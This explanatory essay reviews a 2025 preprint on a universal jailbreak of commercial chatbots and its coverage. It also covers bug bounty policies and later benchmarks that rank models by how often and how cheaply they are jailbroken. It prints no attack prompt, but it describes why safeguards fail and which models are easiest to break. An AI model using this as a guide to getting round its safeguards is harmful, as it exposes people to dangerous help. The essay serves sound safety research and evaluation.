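# Ben-Gurion University's 2025 "Dark LLMs" paper on a universal jailbreak of commercial chatbots

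## What the paper claims and what it reports

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict and produce text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on LLMs. Chatbot companies add safeguards, either trained into the model or placed around it, to stop it from giving harmful help. A jailbreak is input written to make a model answer requests its safeguards should refuse. On 15 May 2025, four researchers at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, in Israel, posted a short paper reporting that one jailbreak had worked on nearly all the models they tested. They also warned that models with no working safeguards are a growing danger.

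"Dark LLMs: The Growing Threat of Unaligned AI Models" (2025), by Michael Fire, Yitzhak Elbazis, Adi Wasenstein and Lior Rokach, is under two thousand words long, excluding references, and describes its experiment in a single paragraph. The computer-science bibliography dblp lists it only as a preprint, meaning a paper that researchers post online themselves, outside any journal.

"Dark LLMs" uses "unaligned" to mean that a model lacks working safeguards against misuse, not that it has harmful goals of its own. Rokach drew a similar distinction in a newspaper article that Americans for Ben-Gurion University summarised in *The AI Tsunami is Here* (2026), where he said that AI systems can cause harm unintentionally and that people can also exploit them on purpose. The 2025 paper is about deliberate exploitation by people.

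Fire is a senior lecturer who founded the Fire AI Lab and works on safe AI, data science, and security and privacy, according to Ben-Gurion University's page *Michael Fire*. Rokach is a long-standing professor in machine learning. Ben-Gurion University later announced his appointment to the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, whose 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The paper has only a weak link to Cyber@BGU, the university's umbrella organisation for cyber security research. Of the four authors, only Rokach is on the staff list on Cyber@BGU's *meet the team* page, and all four give the university as their only affiliation.

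### Training, safeguards and jailbreaks

A developer builds an LLM by training it to predict the next word in enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the right word slightly more likely next time. The model learns grammar, chemistry and tax law because they all help it predict the next word, and if the text includes a guide to laundering money, it learns some of that too. What it learns from the guide isn't stored in one place where an engineer could delete it.

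At this stage the model only continues text. Developers then train it on sample answers and on people's ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions but declines harmful ones. Many also add separate filters around it. The extra training makes some outputs much less likely, but it doesn't necessarily remove the information the model would use to produce them.

The finished chatbot has two trained tendencies that can conflict. *Proceed with Caution*, Ben-Gurion University's press release on the paper, describes following the user's instructions as the system's primary goal and avoiding harmful content as its secondary one. Jailbreaks often set up a scenario in which following instructions takes priority. This can work because a trained refusal is a likely response to a particular piece of text, so the chatbot may refuse a request in one wording and answer it in another. Safety training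 covers a finite number of wordings, and users keep inventing new ones.

### The argument

Put as strongly as the text allows, the authors' case has four steps:

1. Models trained on web-scale text absorb dangerous knowledge, even when developers try to curate the text.
2. Safeguards hide that knowledge without removing it.
3. A jailbreak therefore exposes it, to anyone who can type.
4. Where people can download a model and alter it, they can strip the safeguards for good, and nobody can recall the copies.

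The first step is hard to dispute in general terms. Fire and colleagues list bomb-making, money laundering, hacking and insider trading among the subjects that models can pick up. The argument depends mostly on the second step. If the knowledge stays in the model, the safeguards have to hold against every wording anyone tries, while an attacker needs only one that works. The experiment is meant to support the third step.

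The fourth depends on who holds the model. A company can change, filter or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model (Fire and colleagues say "open-source") and run them at home. Once someone shares an uncensored version, they argue, no company, update or regulation can erase it from a private laptop. They add that such models are multiplying, with more than 15,800 LLMs on sharing platforms like Hugging Face by the middle of 2023, and that they are getting cheaper to train and run. An attacker can also use one model to write jailbreaks for another. They fear that abilities once confined to states and organised crime will reach anyone with a laptop or a phone.

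In the university's release, Rokach adds that models that reason well can "connect the dots" and produce new harmful content from individually harmless fragments. This makes the warning more serious, but it conflicts somewhat with the first step, because a model that can work out a dangerous answer does not need to have that answer in its training data.

In the abstract, Fire and colleagues write that the "fundamental vulnerability" to jailbreaks comes from the training data, which conflates two claims. Harmful data plausibly explains why a jailbroken model has something harmful to reveal, but it doesn't obviously explain why the jailbreak works. The university's own explanation is the tension between helpfulness and refusal, which doesn't depend on harmful data. On that account, a model trained only on harmless text could still be jailbroken, though it would have less to reveal. The paper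 cites no test that separates the two explanations.

The models learned their dangerous material largely from public text, so the added danger depends on how much more a person gets from a jailbroken chatbot than from patiently searching the web. Fire and colleagues say that LLMs are "democratizing access" to such knowledge, which may well be true, but they do not measure this difference, and their argument needs it.

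### Three kinds of dark LLM, and two ways to be universal

Fire and colleagues define dark LLMs as models designed without ethical guardrails or modified through jailbreak techniques. In practice, the term covers three rather different things.

Some dark LLMs are products for criminals. The paper's examples are WormGPT and FraudGPT, which their sellers advertise as having no guardrails and helping with fraud and cybercrime. Others are ordinary open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose restrictions a user has removed. The third kind is a jailbroken commercial chatbot, which is the same ChatGPT or Gemini that everyone else uses, but with safeguards that have failed for one conversation.

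These cases have different remedies. A company can quickly repair its hosted chatbot, and the jailbreak doesn't change the model itself. Meta cannot repair a copy of Llama that someone has stripped of its safeguards and saved on their own computer. A criminal service might disappear if the police find its operators, though the underlying model may survive. "Dark LLMs" moves between these cases quickly, sometimes within a paragraph. This matters because its experiment concerns jailbreaks of existing models, notably commercial ones, and provides no evidence about how capable WormGPT is or how many people use it.

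"Universal" also has two meanings. A jailbreak can be universal across requests, so that one input gets a given model to answer questions about drugs, hacking or anything else, and an attacker doesn't need a new trick for each question. It can also be universal across models, so that the same input works on rival companies' products. This suggests a weakness in how the whole industry builds these systems, since several companies are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Fire and colleagues claim both kinds, saying that their attack compromised multiple leading models and got them to answer "almost any question".

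Fire and colleagues do not claim to be the first to find such a jailbreak. They cite 2024 work in which simple character sequences got past the safeguards of several leading models. They also cite a bypass published in April 2025, a month before their own paper, which its discoverers likewise said worked on a wide range of LLMs. Their paper mostly adds a complaint that a known method had gone unfixed for months.

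### The experiment and its omissions

"Dark LLMs" starts from a jailbreak published on Reddit more than seven months earlier, in the autumn of 2024 at the latest. The researchers tried it on a set of LLMs that included leading commercial systems, and many were still vulnerable. They then developed a broader version of the same idea, which got past the safeguards of "nearly all" the models they evaluated. Once it had worked, the models answered virtually any query. They also offered examples of illegal activities in various fields, often with step-by-step instructions, though the wording leaves open whether the researchers had asked for them. The university's release lists theft, narcotics, insider trading and hacking as subjects. The researchers then reported the problem to several companies and found the response poor.

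"Dark LLMs" reports only two results, "many" for the public method and "nearly all" for the extended one, and gives no numbers for either.

The paper also does not identify any model it tested. It mentions ChatGPT and Gemini as examples of expensive models that jailbreaks in general can defeat, and the university's release names ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as examples of modern chatbots. TechRepublic's *AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Security Threat is 'Immediate, Tangible, and Deeply Concerning'* nonetheless presented all three as systems that the researchers had shown to be open to manipulation. That may be correct, but readers cannot confirm it from the paper. Without names and versions, they cannot tell whether the newest models failed or only older ones still in service. They also cannot tell whether the researchers used the consumer chatbots, with their outer filters, or a programming interface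 that may have had fewer. If a company says it has since fixed the fault, there is no identified result to check that claim against. Without a count of the models tested, "nearly all" could mean four out of five or twenty-nine out of thirty.

The claim of "virtually any query" depends just as much on the number of requests tested. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gave harmful answers to all twenty requests it received. Even if those twenty were a fair sample of all harmful requests, the result would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a model that refuses about one in seven. If it answered all of two hundred requests, that figure would drop to about one in seventy. The sample may also not have been fair. Questions about insider trading are probably easier to get answered than questions about nerve agents, which companies tend to guard against far more heavily.

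Researchers usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers when a given jailbreak is used. Fire and colleagues do not, so their results cannot be used to compare companies' safeguards or to measure whether those safeguards have improved since. They also do not report how often the same models answered the same requests without a jailbreak. The models would have answered some of them anyway. Chatbots will explain in general terms how insider trading works, for example, because law students also ask about it. Without that comparison, such answers count as successes for the jailbreak.

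The paper does not mention any expert checking the chatbots' answers, or any rule for deciding what counted as a harmful one. A chatbot can give confident, numbered steps for making a drug and get the chemistry wrong. The experiment, as described, shows that refusals failed, but it leaves open whether a criminal would have got usable help, and most of the paper's warnings depend on the answer.

The researchers withheld the attack itself, with good reason. If nearly every model was vulnerable and companies were slow to respond, publishing the jailbreak would have given it to the people the paper warns about. This reason is a bit weaker for the original Reddit method, which was already public, but pointing readers to it would still have done some harm and little good. Withholding the attack means outsiders cannot repeat the test, though the researchers could have reduced this problem by giving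 the attack in confidence to an independent group and publishing that group's results.

Safety does not explain the other omissions. An attacker would gain nothing from a count of prompts, a success rate or a description of how the authors graded the answers. Naming the vulnerable models would give abusers little extra guidance, since the paper claims that nearly all are vulnerable. More likely, Fire and colleagues were writing a warning and treated the experiment as an illustration of it. Read that way, the paragraph supports the modest and quite believable claim that by May 2025 some leading chatbots still fell to a method that had been public since the previous year. It cannot support any estimate of how often or how badly chatbots failed, or identify which products did.

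### The university's two accounts

The university's first release makes a stronger claim than the paper. In the release, Fire says "Every model we tested produced illicit and unethical responses", while the paper says "nearly all". Both could be true if every model gave at least one bad answer but the full jailbreak failed on one or two, though neither text explains this. *Dark language models*, a machine-translated English version of the release on the Israeli science site Hayadan, goes further and reports dangerous answers in "100% of cases, after the hack". The translation also turns Fire's surname into "Pierre". The phrase "after the hack" means the figure leaves out any model on which the hack did not work. "Nearly all" is the wording to use because it is the most cautious of the three and the closest to the work.

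A second release, Ben-Gurion University's *Clear and Present Danger*, refers to "a new study" led by Fire and Rokach. It is undated, but two details suggest that it came out in 2026, probably in the first half. It places both men in the Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science, which did not exist when they posted the paper. Ben-Gurion University's *Stein Faculty of Computer and Information Science* page dates the faculty's founding to the summer of 2025, and CE Noticias Financieras' *Ben-Gurion University inaugurates the Stein School of Computer and Information Science* (2025) reported its inauguration under the Stein name on 24 December. Rokach also remarks in the release that awareness of the problem has grown "over the past year".

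The release almost certainly does not describe a second study. It names no paper, and the researchers appear to have posted no second preprint on the subject. The method, findings and recommendations match those of 2025, down to the one major company that never replied (the paper itself has "several"). Only the commentary is new. Rokach grants that some companies now test their own systems for weaknesses, though he thinks the effort falls far short, and the researchers press harder for mandatory oversight and independent testing. When the university repeats that "every model tested" had vulnerabilities, it is most likely describing the same experiment, so nobody should count it as a replication.

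### The five proposals

Fire and colleagues want companies to patch jailbreaks as soon as they become known. Beyond that they make five proposals:

- Developers should train models on curated text that leaves out harmful material such as bomb-making instructions and extremist manifestos, using AI tools to help with the screening.
- Every deployment should include an LLM firewall, a separate filter that screens what goes into a model and what comes out, of the kind that IBM offers in Granite Guardian and Meta in Llama Guard.
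- Researchers should perfect machine unlearning, which means altering a trained model so that it loses particular knowledge without training it again from the start, so that developers can remove dangerous capabilities from models already released.
- Developers should keep permanent teams for red teaming (testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would), publish the results, and offer bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws that fall within a stated scope.
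- Governments, educators and civil society should treat unaligned LLMs as a security risk comparable to unlicensed weapons, and should restrict casual access to them, above all for minors.

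## How companies, the press and critics responded

The researchers' demand for quick patches grew out of their attempt to report the jailbreak. Fire and colleagues write that they contacted several leading LLM providers through official channels, including bug bounty schemes and direct messages, and found the response "underwhelming". Several companies never replied, and others answered that their bounties didn't cover such flaws and suggested a different channel.

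Ben-Gurion University gives a different account in its release, saying that one major company did not reply and the others dismissed the jailbreak as a non-critical issue. The researchers add that most companies consider such problems minor compared with privacy breaches or software bugs.

Late replies might explain why the number of silent companies fell from "several" to one, though neither text mentions any. The difference between "out of scope" and "non-critical" matters more, because a company can consider a jailbreak serious and still refuse to handle it through a scheme set up for stolen data and broken logins. If so, the company was redirecting the researchers rather than dismissing them, and a lot depends on whether they tried the other channel and what happened, which they don't say. They also don't name a company, date any message or quote a reply, and they have published none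 of the correspondence, so outsiders cannot check either account and no company faces a specific accusation.

The complaint is still believable, because others have had similar trouble. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) describes an earlier team that reported a flaw in commercial language software, got little response and found that most providers had not fixed it at the time. *About Jailbreaks/Safety Bypasses reports*, a post on OpenAI's forum, complains that people who send the company a detailed report will probably hear nothing back.

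Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many of the AI researchers they spoke to did not know what reporting options existed, particularly at OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers often have two or three email addresses for different kinds of report. A jailbreak that works across rival companies' models is harder still to report, because companies don't share reports with one another by default and the discoverer has to file one with each.

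### Why companies treat jailbreaks differently from bugs

An engineer can fix an ordinary software bug by rewriting the faulty lines of code, then run the attack again to confirm that it fails. A model learns to refuse through training, so there are no such lines to rewrite. More training against one wording of a jailbreak may leave other wordings working, or may make the model refuse innocent questions that look similar. A chatbot also normally picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so the same jailbreak can fail one day and work the next even if the model hasn't changed.

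Paying for jailbreak reports is also difficult. Companies usually pay bounties per flaw, but one jailbreak can have thousands of wordings, so a company that paid for each wording could pay for the same weakness repeatedly.

OpenAI used part of this reasoning when it opened its bounty in April 2023. Its terms, quoted in TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd*, put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" because model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The company asked people to report these issues through a separate form so that its researchers could use the reports to improve the model. OpenAI's November 2025 policy on software vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2025) also excludes jailbreaks and directs people to "dedicated channels". Since OpenAI had much the same exclusion before and after May 2025, it very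 probably applied then too. Anyone who submitted a jailbreak to the bounty that spring could have expected the answer that Fire and colleagues describe.

Most of the industry took a similar position. Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no established policy and 18 percent mentioned AI risks. Jailbreaks were in scope 27 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the model will read. According to Longpre and colleagues, Google divides prompt attacks into four kinds and accepts three of them in its bounty program. It sends the fourth, content violations, to separate channels.

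A decent argument against this is what Piao and colleagues call the outcome-oriented view, which holds that whether an attack defeats a protection matters much more than how it does so. OpenAI's newer terms are closer to this view. Its public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026, pays for attacks in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent, provided the attack works at least half the time (OpenAI, 2026). These attacks exploit the same probabilistic behaviour as jailbreaks and have no single faulty line of code either, so unpredictability can't be the whole reason for leaving jailbreaks out. A more important difference is probably the victim. A hijacked agent leaks someone else's data, while a jailbroken chatbot gives attackers text they asked for, and any harm comes later and elsewhere.

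Companies have also found a way to pay for jailbreaks by limiting them to specific subjects. On 14 May 2025, the day before the Ben-Gurion paper appeared, Anthropic announced a bounty of up to $25,000 to test a filter it had not yet released. It wanted jailbreaks that were universal across requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), from July, asked for one prompt that would get its ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions on biological and chemical safety. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to do the same with GPT-5. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) made the scheme a continuing private programme and raised the reward to $50,000. The fixed questions solve much of the practical problem, because they give judges a clear test and the company pays for an attack that opens up a whole subject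 rather than for every odd answer.

None of these schemes covers what the Ben-Gurion team reported. OpenAI's private programme concerns biology, and its participants sign a non-disclosure agreement. The public one still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to harm and has a discrete fix. If the team had submitted the chatbots' answers on theft, narcotics and insider trading under the 2026 terms, it would probably have received the same reply as before.

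Being sent to another channel also has a disadvantage. In a comparison by Longpre and colleagues, OpenAI's security bounty provides for coordination with other organisations and public disclosure, but its form for reporting content provides for neither. The same researchers have built a free tool that can send one report to several developers at once, which is roughly what someone with a jailbreak for rival companies' models needs.

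### From the preprint to the headlines

Ian Sample reported on the paper in the Guardian on 21 May 2025, six days after the researchers posted it, and asked the companies for comment. OpenAI replied that its o1 model could reason about the company's safety policies and that this made it more resistant to jailbreaks. Microsoft sent a link to a blog post about its work against jailbreaks.

Neither company disputed or addressed the finding. A model that resists jailbreaks better on average can still be vulnerable to a particular one, and ChatGPT was also running on models other than o1 at the time. OpenAI did not say whether the researchers' attack worked on o1 or any of the others. In fairness, the paper it was responding to named no models.

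The Guardian's headline described "most AI chatbots" as easily tricked. This went slightly beyond the evidence, because it is not known how many chatbots the researchers tested or which ones. Other outlets went further. TechRepublic, which took several of its quotations from the Guardian, presented three named products as manipulated and listed bomb-making guides among the things compromised models could produce. Fire and colleagues mention bomb-making as something models can learn from their training data, but do not report it as a result. Tech.co's *Study* (2025) credited the research to the website that hosts the preprint.

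Landymore's Futurism article, *It's Still Ludicrously Easy to Jailbreak the Strongest AI Models*, gives chemical weapons as an example of what the chatbots would explain, though the Ben-Gurion paper never mentions them. The article also describes a separate jailbreak, by other researchers, that worked on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 3.7. A hurried reader could easily think the Ben-Gurion experiment tested those models. The full headline adds that the companies "Don't Care". Some unanswered messages and some referrals to another form are weak evidence for that, particularly since Anthropic had offered money for jailbreaks the week before.

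The OECD's *Studies Warn of AI Chatbot Jailbreaking Vulnerability* (2025) is an entry in the organisation's monitor of AI incidents. An AI system wrote the text, which carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views. The entry classes the story as an incident, meaning that harm has happened, rather than a hazard, meaning that harm might happen. But the researchers had put the questions to the chatbots themselves and reported no victim, so a count of AI harms based on the database would include a laboratory test.

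### Experts and critics

The outside experts journalists consulted mostly agreed with the warning. Ihsen Alouani, who works on AI security at Queen's University Belfast, told the Guardian that companies should invest more in red teaming and in making models more robust, rather than relying solely on front-end safeguards. Peter Garraghan of Lancaster University, whose comments Landymore also quotes, said organisations should treat LLMs like any other critical software component, with rigorous security testing and continuous red teaming. Both were talking about jailbreaks in general, so their agreement adds no evidence about this one.

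Justin St-Maurice, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, also agreed, but his reasoning may partly excuse the companies. In Computerworld's *How ‘dark LLMs’ produce harmful outputs, despite guardrails*, he describes LLMs as "probabilistic pattern-matchers" without enforceable rules, and calls jailbreaks "not just likely, but inevitable". A reader commenting on Slashdot's *Most AI Chatbots Easily Tricked Into Giving Dangerous Responses, Study Finds* (2025) said more bluntly that a statistical interface to data will expose that data to a well-chosen query, and that this isn't news. If they are right, nobody can prevent jailbreaks, and it seems unfair to blame companies for failing to do so.

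Some jailbreak will probably always exist, but companies can still affect how much work an attacker has to do. Suppose each attempt has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success. An attacker who makes a thousand attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^1000). If the company closes the account after twenty attempts, the chance falls to about 2 percent. Inevitability is also a poor excuse for the failure that Fire and colleagues describe, because a company can look up a jailbreak that has been on Reddit for seven months and test its own chatbot against it.

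Another Slashdot commenter objected that the paper reads like an opinion piece. The commenter complained that it lacks the usual account of methods and results, its section headings are dramatic, many of its references are web pages or preprints, and its authors acknowledge using ChatGPT to edit it. Some of this is unimportant, since machine learning papers routinely cite preprints and editing help has no bearing on whether a jailbreak worked. The complaint about missing results is correct. The best reply is that a warning can need less evidence than a measurement, and the paper cites other teams' work for the broader claim that such attacks succeed.

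### Is the information already available?

Slashdot readers most often complained that chatbots only repeat what anyone can find. One pointed out that the chatbots' words had been scraped from the web. Another said they had just watched a YouTube video on making nitroglycerin, and a third observed that any good library has books on drugs and hacking, which also have lawful readers. OpenAI now applies a version of this argument in its public safety bounty, which excludes jailbreaks that return information "easily findable via search engines".

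Rokach's first answer is that the threat combines "accessibility, scalability, and adaptability", as he puts it in Ben-Gurion University's release. Unlike a library book, a chatbot can tell a reader which step went wrong and rewrite its instructions for the equipment the reader owns, and it can do this for any number of people at once. His second answer is that what a model pieces together need not be on any single page. He adds that AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as describing them, could become unwitting accomplices to crime.

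These mechanisms are plausible, but testing them requires a comparison with ordinary web search, which the Ben-Gurion researchers did not make. Hong and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for biology in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices in their randomised trial attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of producing a virus from genetic material. One group could use LLMs and the other had to rely on the internet. In the LLM group, 5.2 percent completed the whole sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet group, a difference that chance could easily explain.

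This result supports the Slashdot readers only weakly. The percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from nine percentage points worse with an LLM to six points better, so the trial could have missed a near doubling of the success rate. The LLM group did better on four of the five individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 percent succeeded, against 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of conventional statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that LLM help multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

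So for laboratory biology with the models of mid-2025, the best guess is a modest benefit, though there may be no benefit at all. That estimate doesn't necessarily apply to every subject on the researchers' list. Much of the difficulty in a laboratory is manual, and a novice with perfect instructions can still contaminate the cells. In fraud, a persuasive e-mail to the victim is a large part of the work, and a chatbot can write all of it. The added danger there could be considerably greater, even though every trick in the e-mail has been on the web for years.

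## Whether universal jailbreaks still work on commercial chatbots

A commercial chatbot adds to these dangers only if people can still get past its safeguards. When Fire and colleagues posted their paper, their best outside support was an April 2025 report, *Novel Universal Bypass for All Major LLMs*. In it, McCauley, Yeung and colleagues at HiddenLayer, which sells AI security, said that a single prompt could work on all the major models.

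By December 2025, safeguards had improved somewhat. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says the institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours, between one generation of models and the next.

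### FAR.AI's test of four flagship models

In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the kind of count that the Ben-Gurion paper lacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They used 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. Outside experts reviewed the more technical half of the requests.

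Timm and colleagues gathered 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 jailbreaks. They assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500. They first tested each jailbreak on eight requests per domain, and only those that did well went on to larger sets. They called a jailbreak universal if its attack success rate on a model was above 75 percent in at least one domain.

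| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random ones | Among 500 expert-guided ones | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

About one in 16 random combinations was universal on Grok 4.5, and about one in 56 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker with the red-teamer's experience could expect most first attempts on Grok to produce a reusable jailbreak. The jailbreaks were clearly responsible for the answers, because the models answered few requests without them. When the researchers sent each of the 360 requests ten times without a jailbreak, Grok answered 15 at least once, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol answered one each, and Fable 5 answered none.

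With no successes in 1,000 random attempts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. That is a sixth of Gemini's rate, so the difference between the models is real. But Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at over 100 million, and 0.3 percent of 100 million is 300,000 working jailbreaks. The result shows that universal jailbreaks are rare among these combinations on the two strongest models, but it can't rule them out. The 500 expert-guided failures are probably better evidence of strength, since the same choices worked so often elsewhere, but they aren't a random sample, so they don't give a similar limit.

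The test also used only fixed prompts. The researchers left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which take more resources to run but can be particularly effective against well-defended models.

Automated graders judged which answers counted as successes, but when people checked a sample, they found that the graders had missed 23.6 percent of the real ones. If those misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on 75 percent of requests would score about 57 percent and not count as universal. To count, it would have to work on about 98 percent. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low.

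The problem is worse in biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 67 percent on average. This may partly explain why the researchers found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the same method found ten on the older Grok 4.3. It also casts little doubt on the zeros for Anthropic and OpenAI, because people read 200 responses from slightly older models by those two companies and found no successful jailbreak.

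The dollar figures are less reliable than the counts. The $58 and $278 are the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. A stricter estimate discounts near-duplicates and assumes the attacker confirms that a jailbreak is reliable. Outside biology, it puts the cost at $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), advertises $24 for hacking help from Grok, where the stricter estimate is $206. The $14,000 is a statistical minimum that would have been higher if FAR.AI had tried more jailbreaks and still found nothing. All these figures assume an attacker who has FAR.AI's tools.

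FAR.AI isn't a complete outsider, since it had earlier worked with OpenAI to test and improve GPT-5's safeguards, according to its own *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*. Still, the security company F5 reached a similar ranking in *Capability is closing the open-closed gap* (2026), placing Fable 5 first for security and Grok 4.5 last.

### Why weapons and hacking are a special case

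FAR.AI uses "universal" in a much narrower sense than the Ben-Gurion paper, where it means that a jailbreak works on rival companies' models and for almost any question. FAR.AI would count a jailbreak as universal even if it worked only on Grok and only for explosives. But its results would leave out a jailbreak that got all four chatbots to write scam e-mails and explain drug production if it failed on weapons and hacking.

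The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by their scope, their ease of use and the capability they give an attacker (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). These grades would be more useful than a single word with two meanings.

A chatbot that resists weapons requests may still help with fraud or drugs, because companies have put most of their effort into a few subjects. In the FAR.AI test, protection varied by subject even without jailbreaks. OpenAI's outer filters, which act before the model answers, blocked most requests about biology and hacking but at most 11 percent of those about explosives. Google's blocked nearly everything in biology and almost nothing else, while Fable 5's blocked every request in all five domains. OpenAI's model still resisted the explosives jailbreaks, so its trained refusals must have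 stopped many of them.

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a FAR.AI talk, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. The Ben-Gurion team's examples (theft, narcotics and insider trading) probably belong with the ten-minute requests. Timm and colleagues reasonably argue that a company with weak safeguards against weapons is likely to have weak ones elsewhere, but strong safeguards against weapons don't imply strong ones elsewhere. OpenAI says in its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* that this later model handles requests to commit fraud more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but that only compares it with the company's own previous product.

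### Attacks that still succeed

Other tests have found weaknesses in the strongest models, even on the most dangerous subjects. The UK institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before OpenAI released GPT-5.6, according to the security vendor Penligent, which was summarising OpenAI's documentation. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI fixed the ones it knew about, but the institute expected further work to find similar ones. So FAR.AI's zero for GPT-5.6 Sol probably reflects the limits of fixed prompts more than the limits of what a skilled team can do.

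*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), by Nicola Franco, tested Fable 5 and another Anthropic model with four families of automated attack and 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Franco concluded that even the best models remain "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". Cisco, which sells AI security, reported success rates of up to 88 percent when its researchers sought information on biological weapons from major chatbots, according to Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). Those rates are hard to reconcile with FAR.AI's zeros in biology. Different grading may explain some of the gap, since FAR.AI counted only specific, actionable answers.

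In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported that a strong automated attack still evaded filters deployed by Anthropic, their employer. They also tested whether jailbreaking makes a model's answers worse, which neither the Ben-Gurion team nor FAR.AI could determine because they hadn't checked whether the answers they obtained were correct. Across 28 jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1 percent of its performance on science benchmarks. The much stronger Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7 percent at its highest reasoning setting, so companies can't rely on jailbreaks to make answers much worse.

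The models in FAR.AI's July test are no longer the newest. Gray Swan, another AI security company, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. For requests about biological weapons, the chance was 2.9 percent on GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2 percent on Gemini 4 Neon, both released in November 2026. For chemical weapons, it was 1.4 and 5.7 percent. These figures can't be compared directly with FAR.AI's percentages, which count jailbreaks that work across a whole domain. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of getting at least one answer about biological weapons after 24 attempts on Astra or 11 on Neon.

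Real attempts aren't independent, because some people are much better at jailbreaking than others. In Gray Swan's public contest that November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, 2.8 percent of which succeeded. Nearly three quarters of the participants never succeeded. The claim that a jailbreak exposes dangerous knowledge to "anyone who can type" is therefore too strong for the best-defended models and subjects, unless someone skilled shares a working prompt.

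### Patching and the seven-month complaint

That exception matters because Fire and colleagues complained about a shared method, the jailbreak that had been on Reddit for more than seven months.

Timm and colleagues say that companies patch prompts that circulate widely. They therefore expected exact copies to work less well, and wrote fresh versions of the underlying ideas, which they say still transfer. This is an informed judgement, since they didn't compare copies with fresh versions, but it makes the Ben-Gurion paper's complaint ambiguous. Companies had failed at something fairly easy if the original Reddit text still worked, but had a much harder problem if only the idea did. The paper refers to a published "method" and, in its abstract, to the "main idea" of the attack, and never says whether the researchers used the original words.

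A company with a strong enough reason can also block more than a single wording of a jailbreak. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government barred foreigners from using it because of a hacking jailbreak, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. The government lifted the restriction after 18 days. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that the model returned with a new filter that blocks the reported technique "in over 99% of cases".

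F5's *Adversarial Tales* adds that Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow, not universal, and admitted that the filter also catches some legitimate coding requests. Blocking one technique in under three weeks is much easier than blocking all of them, but seven months still seems slow by comparison. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, after the repair.

By July 2026 the complaint fitted Google and SpaceXAI much better than OpenAI and Anthropic. FAR.AI drew its techniques mostly from public sources, and it says that publicly described defences, already running in rivals' products, would stop them. Google and SpaceXAI therefore had known defences available. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the evidence mostly counts against the complaint. OpenAI says that it retests GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, which is close to what Fire and colleagues wanted and stops old prompts from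 working again unnoticed.

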